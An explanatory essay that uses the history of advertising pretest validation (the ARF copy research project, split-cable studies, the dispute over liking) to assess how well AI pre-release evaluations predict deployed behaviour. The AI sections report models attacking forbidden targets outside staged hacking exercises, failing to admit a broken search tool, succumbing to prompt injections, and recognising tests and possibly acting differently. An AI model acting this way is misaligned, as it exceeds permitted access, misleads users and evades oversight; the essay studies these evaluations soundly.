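# What the record of advertising pretests suggests about AI evaluations before release

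## What advertising pretests and AI evaluations measure, and what it means to predict

A pretest, or copy test, is a test of an advertisement on a sample of people before it runs. Advertisers use pretests to choose between advertisements, improve them and reject weak ones. Companies that build AI models similarly run pre-deployment evaluations, meaning any tests whose results should inform the decision to release a model.

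Advertising pretests and AI evaluations both matter mainly as forecasts. An advertiser wants to predict the in-market effect, which is the change in sales or brand choice that the advertisement causes once it runs. An AI developer wants to predict deployed behaviour, which is what the released model does with real users and tasks, including how often it misbehaves. Whether a test score predicts the later outcome is an empirical question, and advertising researchers have studied it for several decades longer than AI developers have.

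### An ordinary pretest

In *Copy Test Methods to Pretest Advertisements*, Pechmann and Andrews place the pretest third among four stages of advertising research. Focus groups screen ideas in the first stage and react to a rough version of the advertisement in the second. The pretest then quantifies the effects of the finished or nearly finished advertisement. After it airs, the company tracks results with surveys or sales data.

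ARSgroup, a research firm that has run more than 40,000 pretests, uses a typical procedure for television commercials. To test a new soup commercial, for example, it recruits between 400 and 1,000 randomly selected men and women in four cities and invites them to a research facility, supposedly to judge the pilot of a television programme. When they arrive, they get lists of brands and mark the one they would most like to win in each product category. The firm holds a raffle, and some of them win what they chose. They then watch the programme, which includes the soup commercial and others for unrelated products. Afterwards they choose again from the same lists, and the firm holds another raffle.

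The raw score is the percentage of participants who chose the soup after the programme minus the percentage who chose it before. If 12% chose it before and 18% after, the commercial scores 6. ARSgroup then adjusts this figure because it has found that a brand's existing market share biases the answers. It keeps the adjustment secret, and Pechmann and Andrews object that outsiders therefore cannot replicate its validation work. Three days after the programme, interviewers telephone the participants to find out whether they remember the commercial. The decision whether to use the commercial rests mainly on the adjusted score. ARSgroup advises clients not to use a low-scoring commercial, arguing that it will not improve sales however often it airs.

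The raffle gives participants a small but real stake in their answers, which an opinion question would not. It also limits the method to cheap packaged goods, because products like cars can't be raffled off on this scale.

Other pretests use a control group instead of a before-and-after comparison. The US government's National Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign recruited teenagers in shopping malls and paid them a dollar for ten minutes. Some, chosen at random, watched an anti-drug advertisement twice in a row, and the rest saw no advertisement. Interviewers asked both groups the same questions about drugs. The designers avoided questioning the same teenager twice within such a short time because people may deliberately repeat their first answer or react against being tested.

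In 1982 a group of 21 American advertising agencies proposed nine principles for sound pretests in a document known as PACT. *Copy Testing*, an entry in an online marketing dictionary, lists the principles, which include agreeing in advance on how to use the results, using more than one measure, and providing evidence that the method is reliable and valid.

### Recall, persuasion and liking

Pretests yield three main kinds of score. One is recall, the share of people who remember the advertisement. *Schools of Advertising Research*, a short history of these methods, dates recall scores to the 1940s, when researchers had grown unhappy with recognition, which required respondents only to claim they had seen an advertisement. For recall, respondents had to prove they had seen it and link it to the brand name. The best-known version was Burke's Day-After Recall, the dominant measure of the 1950s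 and 1960s, in which interviewers surveyed audience members the day after a commercial ran.

Persuasion is the shift towards the brand after people see the advertisement, as in the raffle above. The researcher Horace Schwerin, who developed this before-and-after method, argued against recall because buyers can remember a claim and not care about it. *Schools of Advertising Research* reports the complaint that persuasion scores depend on the type of product and on how well respondents already know the brand.

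Liking is how much people enjoy the advertisement. Rosser Reeves, who ran the Ted Bates agency, denied that it was related to sales, and his commercials for the painkiller Anacin were famously annoying and reputedly effective. But a 1985 study by the Ogilvy Center for Research and Development found that people who liked a commercial a lot were twice as likely to be persuaded by it as people who felt neutral. That finding relates liking to persuasion, which is another pretest score, and not to sales. The Advertising Research Foundation, an industry body, later checked all three kinds of score against known sales results.

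Pretests also differ in where people watch. In an on-air test, they see the commercial at home during a normal programme, and the researcher contacts them afterwards. In an off-air test, they see it in a theatre, a mall or some other test room. On-air viewing is more natural, but the researcher has little control over who pays attention or what else is on. A theatre gives the researcher more control and, according to *Schools of Advertising Research*, larger samples. Day-after recall was developed in on-air tests and persuasion scores in off-air tests, so old comparisons of the two measures may partly reflect where people watched.

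### How developers test a model before release

AI developers publish their pre-deployment evaluations in documents called system cards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, covers seven areas, from cyberattack skills to the model's welfare. Most of the tests in system cards fall into four groups.

Capability benchmarks are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes HealthBench Professional, which scores a model's answers on tasks for clinicians. Astra's raw score was 68.2. Because long answers tend to earn extra points, OpenAI deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. This lowers Astra's score to 64.7, compared with 60.5 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Anyone can check this correction, unlike ARSgroup's adjustment for market share,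 which serves the same purpose.

Outside organisations run capability tests too. METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI models, examined Claude Mythos 5.2 before release and judged it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results. METR relied mainly on one task, the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, and on information from Anthropic, which also had the chance to edit METR's summary before METR approved it.

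In another kind of evaluation, OpenAI collects real conversations in which its earlier models responded poorly, gives them to the new model, and counts how often the replies stay within its safety policies. It calls these conversations challenging prompts. They come from production traffic, the real conversations and tasks that a released model handles, but OpenAI picks them for their difficulty and warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. An advertiser would get similarly unrepresentative results by showing a new commercial only to people who had disliked the last one.

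Staged alignment scenarios put the model in an invented situation where it has an opening to misbehave. In a simple one from OpenAI, the model gets a task that normally needs a web search, the search tool does not work, and the evaluators count how often the final answer fails to admit it. GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as Astra. In a more elaborate scenario, the evaluators assign a nearly impossible hacking exercise and place a second copy of the answer on infrastructure outside the assignment. Sol mounted a substantial attack on that forbidden target in 55.4% of runs, and Astra in none.

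In red-teaming, people or other AI models attack the system. Some use jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get a model to do something it would normally refuse, and others use prompt injections, which hide instructions in a web page or file that the model will read. The security company Gray Swan tried 1,810 prompt injections on Astra and estimated an 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts in a given scenario would succeed, compared with 27.0% for Sol. These estimates apply to a persistent attacker and don't measure what an ordinary user would experience.

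The two kinds of test line up as follows.

| | Advertising pretest | Pre-deployment evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Under test | A commercial | An AI model |
| Sample it meets in the test | Respondents | Test prompts and staged tasks |
| Typical scores | Recall, persuasion, liking | Benchmark score, rate of safe replies, rate of misbehaviour, rate of successful attacks |
| What it meets later | The television audience | Production traffic |
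| Outcome of interest | In-market effect, chiefly sales | Deployed behaviour |

Respondents in an advertising pretest correspond to prompts in an AI evaluation because each is a sample of what the product will encounter after launch. In a pretest, however, the respondent reacts to a fixed advertisement, while in an evaluation the model reacts to a fixed prompt. ARSgroup needs its cover story to keep respondents from behaving like test subjects. The commercial itself plays the same way whether or not it is being tested, but an AI model may notice the test and act differently.

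### Validity and audience shift

Predictive validity is how well a test score forecasts the outcome it is meant to forecast. Researchers often express it as a correlation, where 1 means scores and outcomes rise together perfectly and 0 means they show no such relationship. A persuasion score has predictive validity if the commercials that changed more raffle choices also led to more purchases. Measuring this requires commercials with both a score and a sales result, but a company that follows its pretests never gets sales results for the commercials it rejects.

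For AI agents, *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) defines predictive validity as the correlation between the agents' ranking on a benchmark's tasks and their ranking on tasks outside it. The least demanding check it proposes is to split one benchmark at random and see whether the ranking on a sample holds for the whole. The paper says that "passes are uninformative, failures are damning", which is fair because both parts come from the same benchmark. OpenAI says that gains on HealthBench Professional predict gains on its other held-out evaluations much better than older versions of the test do. This leaves a related gap because, as in the Ogilvy study, the test is predicting other tests.

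Ecological validity is how closely the test setting resembles the setting in which the outcome occurs. In the anti-drug pretest, a teenager sat in a small room and watched the advertisement twice on its own, whereas a teenager at home can look at a phone or leave. In AI evaluations, the main worry is evaluation awareness, a model's ability or tendency to recognise that it is being tested. The LessWrong forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's own audit of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the audit's transcripts, readings of the model's internal activity linked an awareness of being tested to a concrete choice it made. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little idea of how far, or in which direction, this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

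A test can lack ecological validity and still predict outcomes. For instance, forced viewing might raise every commercial's score by the same amount, which would leave their ranking unchanged. A test's resemblance to real use is a reason to expect it to predict well, but it can't replace checking the predictions against actual outcomes.

Audience shift is a difference between the people or requests in a test and those after launch. Shoppers who agree to an interview in a mall may differ from the people who later see the commercial. OpenAI ran one of its Astra evaluations on coding tasks from its own employees and cautioned that the results did not directly measure safety for outside customers, whose work differs.

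### Choosing, launching and estimating

How much validity a test needs depends on how it is used. To choose between two options, users only need the test to rank them correctly. The usual measure is directional accuracy, the share of cases in which a test correctly predicts which option will do better, or whether a rate will rise or fall. A distortion that affects both options equally doesn't change their order. OpenAI, for example, presents its scores on challenging prompts mainly as comparisons with earlier models.

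Even the ranking of models can depend on the test set-up, though. OpenAI tested four models on simulated office work, counting unwanted outcomes such as leaked data or unauthorised purchases. Without a written policy on when to ask the user for approval, the rate was 3.4% for Astra, 18.8% for Sol and 19.7% for GPT-5.6 Luna, a related model to Sol. With the policy, which users get by default, the rates were 3.0%, 8.0% and 7.2%. Astra did best both times, but Sol's rate went from more than five times Astra's to less than three times, and Sol and Luna changed places.

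A launch decision needs a cut-off as well as a score. The anti-drug campaign's rule was to recommend airing a youth advertisement if it significantly strengthened an anti-drug belief or weakened the intention to use drugs, in the whole sample or in a subgroup. If the advertisement did the reverse, the rule was to advise against airing it. Pechmann and Andrews point out that the campaign did not correct for the number of comparisons. If an advertisement had no effect, twenty independent comparisons at the usual 5% level would have a 64% chance of producing at least one significant result, helpful or harmful.

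For AI models, the decision before launch is often which safeguards to add. OpenAI found that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cyberattack capability in its safety framework, and released it with stronger protections. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could help a person with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon but could not replace rare experts, and gave the general-release version the same biological safeguards as its predecessor. Some results do not support any decision. When Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5.1 could run online influence campaigns, the score fell in the range associated with harmful manipulation under its policy, but Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test appeared too easy to distinguish between strong models and its targets were simulated people.

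Estimating how often something will happen is the most demanding use, because the number itself has to be right. Advertising tests are used in a similar way in court. When the US Federal Trade Commission suspects an advertisement of deception, it may show the advertisement to about 100 people and a control version, for example one without the disputed claim, to another 100. The percentage of the first group that takes away the misleading message, minus the percentage of the second group that does, estimates what share of viewers get that message from the advertisement itself.

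It is hard to forecast how often an AI model will behave in a certain way, because the rate depends on the situation as much as on the model. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. A forecast based on either figure would require knowing how often real users create such situations and how they word their instructions.

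Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, note that developers want the same evaluations both to stress-test a model in rare situations and to show how often it will misbehave in ordinary use. Picking the hardest cases helps with stress-testing but distorts the estimate of frequency. Their method, deployment simulation, replays earlier real conversations with the unreleased model. They judge its forecasts partly on directional accuracy and partly on rate calibration, meaning how close the predicted rate came to the real one.

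An evaluation can predict the direction of a change correctly and still get the rates wrong, or the reverse. Suppose an evaluation finds that an old model fails 20% of the time and a new one 10%, but the rates in production are 0.02% and 0.01%. The direction is right, but both estimates are too high by a factor of a thousand. Suppose a second evaluation predicts a fall from 0.011% to 0.010%, but the real rate rises from 0.010% to 0.011%. Both estimates are within about 10% of the real rates, but anyone who used them to choose the safer model would choose the wrong one.

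## Testing the tests on known sales winners

In 1977 Ted Dunn told the annual conference of the Advertising Research Foundation (ARF) that advertisers' files could probably show whether pretests predict sales, but that each researcher saw too few cases to tell. He proposed pooling the cases. The ARF made him chairman of a committee to ask companies for their records in strict confidence.

In *The ARF Copy Research Validity Project*, Haley and Baldinger describe how this idea turned into an experiment that took until 1990. Haley was the project's principal analyst, and Baldinger directed marketing research at the ARF. They report that three years of searching for cases "bore little fruit". Some companies would not release theirs, and the cases that existed came disproportionately from certain companies and brands or showed no difference in sales for a pretest to predict.

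The committee then planned its own experiment. Covering every aspect of pretesting would have meant testing 6,480 combinations of conditions, at a cost of about $2 billion. A 1982 plan called for ten pairs of commercials, and the ARF set out to raise about $750,000 for a version of it. By late 1984 it was clear that the ARF would not raise enough. The project went ahead because commercial testing firms ran three of the six test methods at their own expense. In return, the ARF promised to keep their names secret, and the firms promised not to promote the results.

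### Starting from the sales results

The ARF saved more money by checking sales results before pretesting, rather than after as was usual. Its sales figures came from split-cable experiments, in which matched households receive different television advertisements and researchers record what each household buys. These experiments are expensive, and many find no difference. So the committee looked for pairs of commercials in which one was already selling significantly more than the other, and pretested only those pairs.

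Pairs of commercials with a known sales winner were hard to find. Neither commercial could have aired before, the brand could run no other commercials during the experiment and little print advertising in the test markets, and there had to be at least six months of sales data. For a year and a half, the Advertising Research Foundation regularly contacted the research directors of companies that might have a suitable pair. It lost some pairs because companies rolled the commercials out too quickly, and it rejected others because the sales difference, though statistically significant, was only one or two percentage points. By 1989 it had five pairs. In each, the better commercial produced between 8% and 41% more sales than the other.

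All five pairs of commercials were for established brands of food or health and beauty products, with market shares from 7% to 35%. Both commercials in a pair were for the same brand, so its size and reputation could not explain why one did better. Even the project's critics valued this feature.

Reversing the order changed the question, however. The project tested whether a pretest favours the better seller when there is one. An advertiser with two new commercials doesn't know whether one will sell better, and wants to know whether the one with the higher score will. Haley and Baldinger were aware of this difference. They thought two commercials were more likely to differ in a pretest and not in sales than the reverse, but the committee decided that it would learn less from such pairs and could not afford to study them.

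The ARF's study included only pairs of ads that differed in sales, so it could not show how often a pretest finds a winner when two ads sell equally well. Suppose an advertiser pretests 100 pairs, and only 20 of them differ in sales. The pretest finds a clear winner in 12 of those 20 and is right each time. If it also finds a clear winner in 20 of the other 80 pairs, then 12 of its 32 winners will sell more. If it finds one in 60 of the 80, only 12 of its 72 winners will. The ARF's study could not have distinguished between these two pretests.

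False winners do little harm when an advertiser is choosing between two finished commercials that would produce equal sales. They matter more when a low score leads a company to scrap a commercial and pay for another. Leaving out pairs with small sales differences probably also made the pretests look more accurate than they were, since large differences should be easier to detect.

### Six methods and at least 12,000 interviews

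The researchers tested each pair of commercials with six methods, three on-air and three off-air. For each method, they interviewed 400 to 500 people per pair, or roughly 200 to 250 per commercial, for a total of 12,000 to 15,000 interviews. The respondents belonged to the brand's target group, which usually meant they used that type of product.

The on-air firms followed their normal procedures, whose details remain confidential. In the off-air tests, interviewers recruited people in shopping centres and showed each a ten-minute programme with one break of three commercials. The respondents thought they were there to judge the programme. The questions took about half an hour and also covered two unrelated product categories, to disguise which category was of interest.

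The three off-air methods differed in when viewers answered the questions. In one, viewers answered questions about the brand before and after the programme. In another, they answered only afterwards, and researchers compared separate groups of viewers. In the last, viewers saw the commercial a second time, on its own, before answering. The ARF ran all the off-air tests close to the split-cable markets but far enough away that nobody there had seen the commercials.

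### How often the scores picked the better seller

Haley and Baldinger count successes in two ways. The simpler count, directional accuracy, includes every case in which the better seller scored higher, even slightly. Advertisers often air the higher scorer however small its lead, partly because a manager who airs the lower one will be blamed if sales fall. The stricter count also requires the difference in scores to be statistically significant at the 80% level. With about 225 viewers per commercial, two percentages near 50% must differ by about six points to reach that level, so the stricter count excludes many correct choices.

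| Measure | Kind of score | Better seller scored higher | Significantly higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| "One of the best I've seen recently" | Liking | 93% | 40% |
| Average on a five-point liking scale | Liking | 87% | 60% |
| Naming the brand when given only the product category | Recall | 87% | 47% |
| "Told me something new about the product" | Diagnostic question | 87% | 40% |
| Average overall rating of the brand | Persuasion | 84% | 37% |
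| First brand that comes to mind in the category | Brand awareness | 73% | 33% |
| Describing the commercial's situation or visuals | Communication | 67% | 38% |
| Stating the commercial's main point | Communication | 60% | 40% |

The liking figures come from 15 comparisons, five pairs in each of the three off-air methods, so 87% means 13 correct choices and 93% means 14. The brand rating appeared in four of the six methods, which gives about 20 comparisons.

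Researchers had long avoided asking people whether they liked a commercial, because they thought the question turned respondents into critics. After the final report, Van Pelt, a senior vice president at the testing firm Gallup & Robinson, wrote that the strength of liking as a measure had surprised his firm. Many others were more surprised that shifts in brand preference, the kind of persuasion score that ARSgroup's raffle produces, did relatively badly. The 84% in the table is for a different question, which asked viewers to rate the brand from "excellent" to "poor" after the commercial. This was Haley and Baldinger's best measure of persuasion, which they defined broadly as making people more favourable to the brand.

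Haley and Baldinger concluded that "copy testing works". They found at least one reasonably successful measure of every type, and took this as support for PACT's advice to use more than one measure. But they picked the best performer of each type after seeing the results, and the average was much lower. The off-air tests were right in 63% of comparisons overall, according to *Advertising Effectiveness Measurement*, a doctoral thesis by Bergkvist (2000) that reviews this research.

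### What chance alone would produce

For the stricter count, Haley and Baldinger set the chance level at 20% and express each result relative to it, so liking's 60% becomes an index of 300. This chance level is doubtful. If viewers like two commercials equally, a test at the 80% confidence level will wrongly show a difference 20% of the time. Half of these errors will favour the commercial that sold less, so only 10% of comparisons will count as successes by luck. The 20% is correct only if Haley and Baldinger tested for a difference in one direction, towards the known sales winner. They don't say which kind of test they ran, but they describe a rule under which either commercial can win, which implies 10%. Liking's index would then be 600.

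The chance level is also higher if viewers clearly prefer one commercial for reasons that have nothing to do with sales. If that were true of every pair, a large enough sample would show a significant difference in nearly all of them, and about half of those differences would favour the better seller by coincidence, so the chance level would be close to 50%.

Liking passes even this harder test. In nine of its 15 comparisons, viewers significantly preferred the commercial that sold better. In two, they preferred the one that sold worse, by a margin that may or may not have been significant. So when viewers significantly preferred one commercial, it was the better seller at least nine times out of 11.

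Those 15 comparisons all involve the same five pairs. If the comparisons were independent, random guessing would get 13 or more right only 0.4% of the time. But the three off-air methods tended to agree, with correlations between 0.53 and 0.68. If they had agreed perfectly, the study would amount to only five independent comparisons, and guessing would get at least four right 19% of the time. The strength of the evidence lies between these two cases.

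The number of measures matters too. A measure with no predictive value has a 1 in 32 chance of getting all five pairs right, as Haley and Baldinger note. But the project examined 35 measures. If they were all worthless and independent of each other, the chance that at least one would get a perfect score is

1 − (31/32)³⁵ ≈ 0.67,

or about 67%. On average, 35/32 of them would do so, which is slightly more than one.

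The real measures were correlated. Persuasion, for instance, had a correlation of 0.87 with liking and 0.73 with recall. The chance of at least one lucky perfect score in the study is therefore below 67%, because 35 overlapping measures amount to fewer separate attempts. The average number of lucky perfect scores stays the same, though, because they tend to occur together on similar measures. So perfect scores on several related measures are weaker evidence than they appear.

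Haley and Baldinger list eight measures that got all five pairs right in at least one off-air method. If 35 measures had no predictive value and each was tried in three methods, about three on average would do this by chance. Eight is more than three, but two of the eight are the same liking question scored in different ways. The brand rating has one of the better records on the list, with all five pairs right in two methods and four in the third. Some of the measures probably had predictive value, but five pairs are too few to rank them.

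Combining measures did not solve this problem. Haley and Baldinger multiplied the best measure of each type by the best of every other type. Five of these combinations, including persuasion times liking and persuasion times recall, were right in 14 of 15 comparisons, but the single measure "one of the best I've seen recently" did as well on its own. Their six-measure equation correctly classified 93% of cases as winners or losers, but they had fitted it to the same ten commercials, so it could easily fail on others.

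More pairs would have helped more than further analysis. The ARF publicly asked for them in April and July 1990, and nobody came forward.

### Why on-air tests did worse

The on-air tests were right in 44% of comparisons, below the 50% expected from guessing, while the off-air tests were right in 63%. Haley and Baldinger nevertheless drew no firm conclusion about on-air testing, for two reasons.

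One difference between the on-air and off-air tests was location. The ARF had matched its off-air test sites to the split-cable markets that supplied the sales figures, while the on-air firms tested as they normally did, typically in four widely scattered markets. Scores for the same commercial can vary from market to market, and Van Pelt reports that Gallup & Robinson had seen this over thousands of tests. The on-air tests might have done better at predicting national sales, but the ARF did not have national sales figures.

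The other reason was the surrounding programme, which can affect how a commercial performs. The off-air tests used the same programme throughout, while the on-air tests used whatever was available.

Both explanations are plausible, but neither is very reassuring for advertisers. On the first, if moving to other markets can push a test below 50%, the off-air tests' 63% may hold only near where they were run, and most advertisers want to predict sales across the country. The second explanation also applies outside the tests, because the programmes around a commercial always vary on real television. Bergkvist cites a 1976 study by Clancy and Ostlund, which found that on-air tests gave less consistent scores when repeated. They blamed many of the same uncontrolled factors, but regarded them as an inherent weakness of on-air testing.

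The project's other comparisons of methods were similarly inconclusive. Off-air tests that questioned people only after the commercial were right 65% of the time, compared with 55% for those that questioned them before and after. But questioning people only afterward means comparing separate groups, which works only if the groups are alike. In this study they happened to match very well, and when Haley and Baldinger corrected for the remaining differences, scores moved by an average of only 0.3 percentage points. Other advertisers' samples might not match as well. Showing the commercial twice improved the diagnostic questions but made recall, persuasion and liking less accurate.

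### The dispute over liking

Rossiter and Eagleson (1994) interpreted the same results very differently in *Conclusions from the ARF's Copy Research Validity Project*. Haley and Baldinger had written that the study could not reject any method or measure, because five pairs can never prove that a measure is unrelated to sales. Rossiter and Eagleson called this "placatory". They accepted a measure for general use only if it made at least 90% correct predictions and beat chance at the 10% significance level. Most of the 35 measures failed. About half of those that passed did not involve liking, so Rossiter and Eagleson thought the industry had exaggerated its importance.

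The two sides were answering different questions. Haley and Baldinger were right that a poor result on five pairs does not show a measure to be useless. Many advertisers would be glad to have a measure that picks the better seller 80% of the time in the long run, but such a measure gets all five pairs right only 33% of the time. An advertiser who is about to pay for a pretest, however, needs evidence that it works, and the project had not supplied any for most of the measures. The two sides agreed that pairs were valuable. *A rejoinder to 'Conclusions from the ARF's Copy Research Validity Project.'* (1994), in the same issue of the journal, begins by thanking Rossiter and Eagleson for appreciating that part of the design.

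Results from new commercials weakened the case for liking. Rossiter and Eagleson added data from two later studies, and Bergkvist reports that measures of the change in persuasion from before to after viewing were right 82% of the time, compared with 50% for liking. This reverses the order in the ARF's own data, as one might expect if the ranking from its five pairs was partly accidental. Bergkvist also cites a 1994 analysis by Blair and Rosenberg that put liking at 41%, recall at 47% and the ARS persuasion score at 100%. That analysis combined the ARF's results with studies by the company that developed the ARS score, so the 100% figure needs independent confirmation.

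There was also evidence for liking. At the ARF's workshop in July 1990, Jim Spaeth of the research firm Viewfacts reported that it was an excellent predictor of sales for five pairs of commercials for *TIME* magazine subscriptions. Of the studies Haley and Baldinger mention, this one comes closest to repeating the ARF's test, though it too had only five pairs. Most of the other supporting studies, like the Ogilvy study of 1985, compare pretest scores with each other. In *Why Liking Matters*, for example, Dubitsky and Walker found that liking was moderately correlated with other measures in a large database of pretests. They recommended using it alongside those measures, and Haley and Baldinger also warned against relying on it alone.

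### Liking before and after a simulated campaign

The ARF project had one group of people rate the commercials and used split-cable experiments to record the purchases of another. It could therefore show that better-liked commercials sold more, but not that liking a commercial led anyone to buy. Bergkvist and Rossiter (2005), in *Does ad likability in copy testing predict the ad's campaign performance?*, followed individuals. They pretested four advertisements, showed them again in a simulated campaign, and then measured what the same people thought of the brands. In the pretest, people who liked an advertisement more also responded better to its brand, and this held for all four. After the campaign, that liking no longer predicted their responses.

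Bergkvist's thesis describes a test with this design in detail. The participants were business students in Stockholm. They saw real print advertisements for a painkiller, a coffee, a pension plan and a brand of jeans, none of them sold in Sweden, so the students had no earlier opinions of the brands. They rated the advertisements in a classroom in late April 1999, saw them twice more in questionnaires that arrived by post in May, and answered final questions about the brands from late May onwards. Of the 121 students who finished, 82 had taken the pretest and the rest formed a control group.

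Liking in the pretest did not significantly improve predictions of students' later beliefs about the brand or attitude to it for any of the four products. It improved the prediction of intention to buy only for the painkiller, where greater liking went with a lower intention. The best predictor of each outcome was usually the answer to the same question in the pretest. Attitude to the brand in April predicted attitude after the campaign for all four products, and intention to buy predicted later intention for three.

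This analysis may understate the role of liking because Bergkvist's calculations include liking and the earlier brand measures together. If enjoying an advertisement improves a person's attitude to the brand and that attitude lasts, the calculations will attribute liking's effect to brand attitude. Still, the results suggest that asking about liking adds little to the forecast once an advertiser has asked about the brand itself.

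But they don't directly contradict the ARF's findings. The ARF asked which of two commercials for a brand would sell more, whereas Bergkvist and Rossiter asked which viewers would think better of a brand after seeing its advertisement. A well-liked commercial might still sell more than a disliked one, for instance because fewer viewers leave the room when it comes on. The students in the Swedish test also had no chance to buy anything, so the outcome was a set of survey answers.

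### The later test of attention measures

The industry still cites the ARF project as proof that pretests work. MediaVillage's *ARF Attention Phase 2 Report Overturns Widely Held Assumptions*, an opinion piece by a researcher who invented a rival measure, notes that 14 of the 35 measures were right more than 90% of the time. It concludes that persuasion and liking together "definitely do ensure" an effect on sales, given enough distribution and spending and a competitive price. Five pairs can't support a claim nearly that strong. Also, 21 of the 35 measures did not exceed 90% accuracy, which fits Rossiter and Eagleson's verdict on the majority.

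The piece contrasts this record with a recent ARF study of twelve companies that pretest video advertisements by measuring attention and, in some cases, emotion. The study covered 32 advertisements. The advertisers rated each one's success in the market on a four-point scale and did not show the testing companies their ratings. The ARF did not limit this study to pairs with a known difference in sales, so it came closer to the situation advertisers face, although the ratings are a much cruder measure than split-cable sales.

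No company's scores explained more than 12% of the variation in success. Every company underrated the most successful advertisement, by 20% to 70%, and all but one overrated a weak advertisement, by 60% to 360%.

The 12% that MediaVillage compares with the older project's 90% is on a different scale. The 90% measures directional accuracy, on which guessing by coin flip would get 50%, while the 12% measures explained variation, on which it would get zero. Explaining 12% of the variation means a correlation of about 0.35. If scores and outcomes both follow a bell curve, a test with that correlation will pick the better of two randomly chosen advertisements about 61% of the time, close to the older project's 63% average for off-air tests. But the 12% was the best result among the 12 companies. Two others claimed to predict sales specifically, and their scores explained 0.4% and 0.07% of the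 variation. On the same assumption, they would pick the better advertisement 52% and 51% of the time.

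## Pretest scores compared with sales experiments and market data

The ARF chose its five pairs of commercials because one in each pair was already selling more than the other. Other researchers have studied advertisements without selecting them for their sales results, including some that had no effect on sales, and checked whether those with higher pretest scores had larger effects on sales.

### 389 split-cable experiments

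The largest such study, *How TV-Advertising Works* (Lodish and colleagues, 1995), analysed 389 split-cable experiments from BehaviorScan, a service of the research company IRI. In a typical experiment, one group of households saw more advertising for a brand over a year than a matched group did, according to *A Summary of Fifty-Five In-Market Experimental Estimates of the Long-Term Effect*. In other experiments, the two groups saw different commercials.

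Lodish and colleagues found no strong relationship between standard recall or persuasion scores and sales. Purchase records don't include pretest scores, so the researchers relied on the experiments' sponsors, who filled out questionnaires on 140 of the experiments, covering strategy, media plans and the commercials. The finding therefore rests on at most 140 experiments, and fewer if some sponsors had no scores to report.

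"No strong relationship" can still mean there is a weak one. If scores and sales effects both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.2, which few people would call strong, the higher-scoring of two random campaigns will have the larger sales effect 56% of the time. The off-air tests in the ARF project averaged 63%, so the two studies' results are closer than they sound.

The studies also differed in that the ARF compared two commercials for the same brand, while Lodish and colleagues looked across many brands and product categories. A pretest might rank one soup's commercials correctly and still fail to show whether a soup commercial will increase sales more than a shampoo commercial. The result from Lodish and colleagues is therefore stronger evidence against holding every brand's commercials to a common cut-off than against using a pretest to choose between two versions.

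Dubé (2014), in *Big Data and Accountability in Marketing*, reports that fewer than half of the experiments found a statistically significant sales effect, even at the lenient 20% level. Some of those significant results will have arisen by chance. But each experiment had about 3,000 households, which Dubé considers too few, so some experiments probably missed real effects. Readers cannot easily tell the chance results from the missed effects because, as *Measuring the Effects of Advertising* points out, the 1995 article gave no confidence interval for each experiment. When television advertising did work, sales rose by 18% on average, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *How and When Advertising Works*.

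Noise of this kind would hide part of any link between pretest scores and sales. But the data were good enough to show that a change of brand, copy or media strategy was more likely to raise sales in categories that people buy often and shops promote little. They also showed that outspending competitors did not generally help.

In 1996, John Philip Jones, an academic, and Margaret Henderson Blair, whose firm sold the ARS persuasion score, attacked the finding about pretests. They accused the study of "poor data hygiene" and argued that, with the right tools, advertisers can identify before airing which ads will sell. Lodish (1997), in *Jones, J.P. and Blair, M.H. on Measuring Advertising Effects*, defended the data and denied that the data supported this claim. Lodish also had an interest in the dispute, since he had worked with IRI, which sold the field experiments.

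In his reply, Lodish also applied Jones's measure of what a campaign sold, Short Term Advertising Strength, to campaigns that BehaviorScan had tested. Jones's measure is based on purchases within seven days of seeing the advertisement, and it agreed poorly with the BehaviorScan results. A pretest can't closely match both, so its apparent validity will depend on which one the researcher treats as the truth.

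Two later updates did not check recall or persuasion scores again. In 2007, Hu, Lodish and Krieger extended the work to more recent experiments in *An Analysis of Real World TV Advertising Tests*, but they called their update "partial". They could not afford to repeat the questionnaires, which had cost more than $1 million. *An Update of Real-World TV Advertising Tests*, by Hu, Hayati and colleagues, added 50 experiments that ran between 2001 and 2008. Both updates examined the effect of showing more advertising, and this effect seemed to have grown for established products since the mid-1990s. The best-known evidence against pretests therefore still comes from experiments completed between 1982 and 1988.

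### The case against day-after recall

Critics have attacked day-after recall more than any other pretest score. The most specific count comes from Josh McQueen, who reviewed IRI's research in 1991. Blair and Schroiff quote his finding in *Advertising today's sale or brand building for tomorrow* that the commercial with better recall failed to match the sales result in 10 of 16 cases. McQueen called this "less than flipping a coin". Six correct out of 16 is below half, but it doesn't show that recall is worse than chance, because random guessing would get six or fewer right 23% of the time. High accuracy is unlikely, though, since a measure that was right 70% of the time in the long run would do this badly in less than 1% of sets of 16.

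Procter & Gamble, which had done much to make day-after recall the industry's standard, reportedly carried out a larger review. Chuck Young's *The Advertising Research Handbook* (2005), the usual source, says the company examined 100 split-cable tests from ten years and found no significant relationship between recall and sales. With 100 tests, a correlation has to reach about 0.2 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so the review would probably have detected a moderate relationship but could easily have missed a weak one. The account is second-hand and the analysis was private, so outsiders cannot check how the company defined a sales effect or which commercials it included.

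Blair and Schroiff cite a similar conclusion from 1989 by an unnamed advertiser they describe as one of the world's top five. They also cite Harold Ross, who in 1982 judged recall "a very poor measure" of a commercial's effect on purchases, and Larry Gibson, who in 1983 called the evidence for recall "checkered". The advertising executive David Ogilvy wrote that nobody had demonstrated a relationship between recall and sales, and complained that most advertisers insisted on using recall anyway. He noted that commercials with celebrities tended to score above average on recall and below average on changing people's brand preference.

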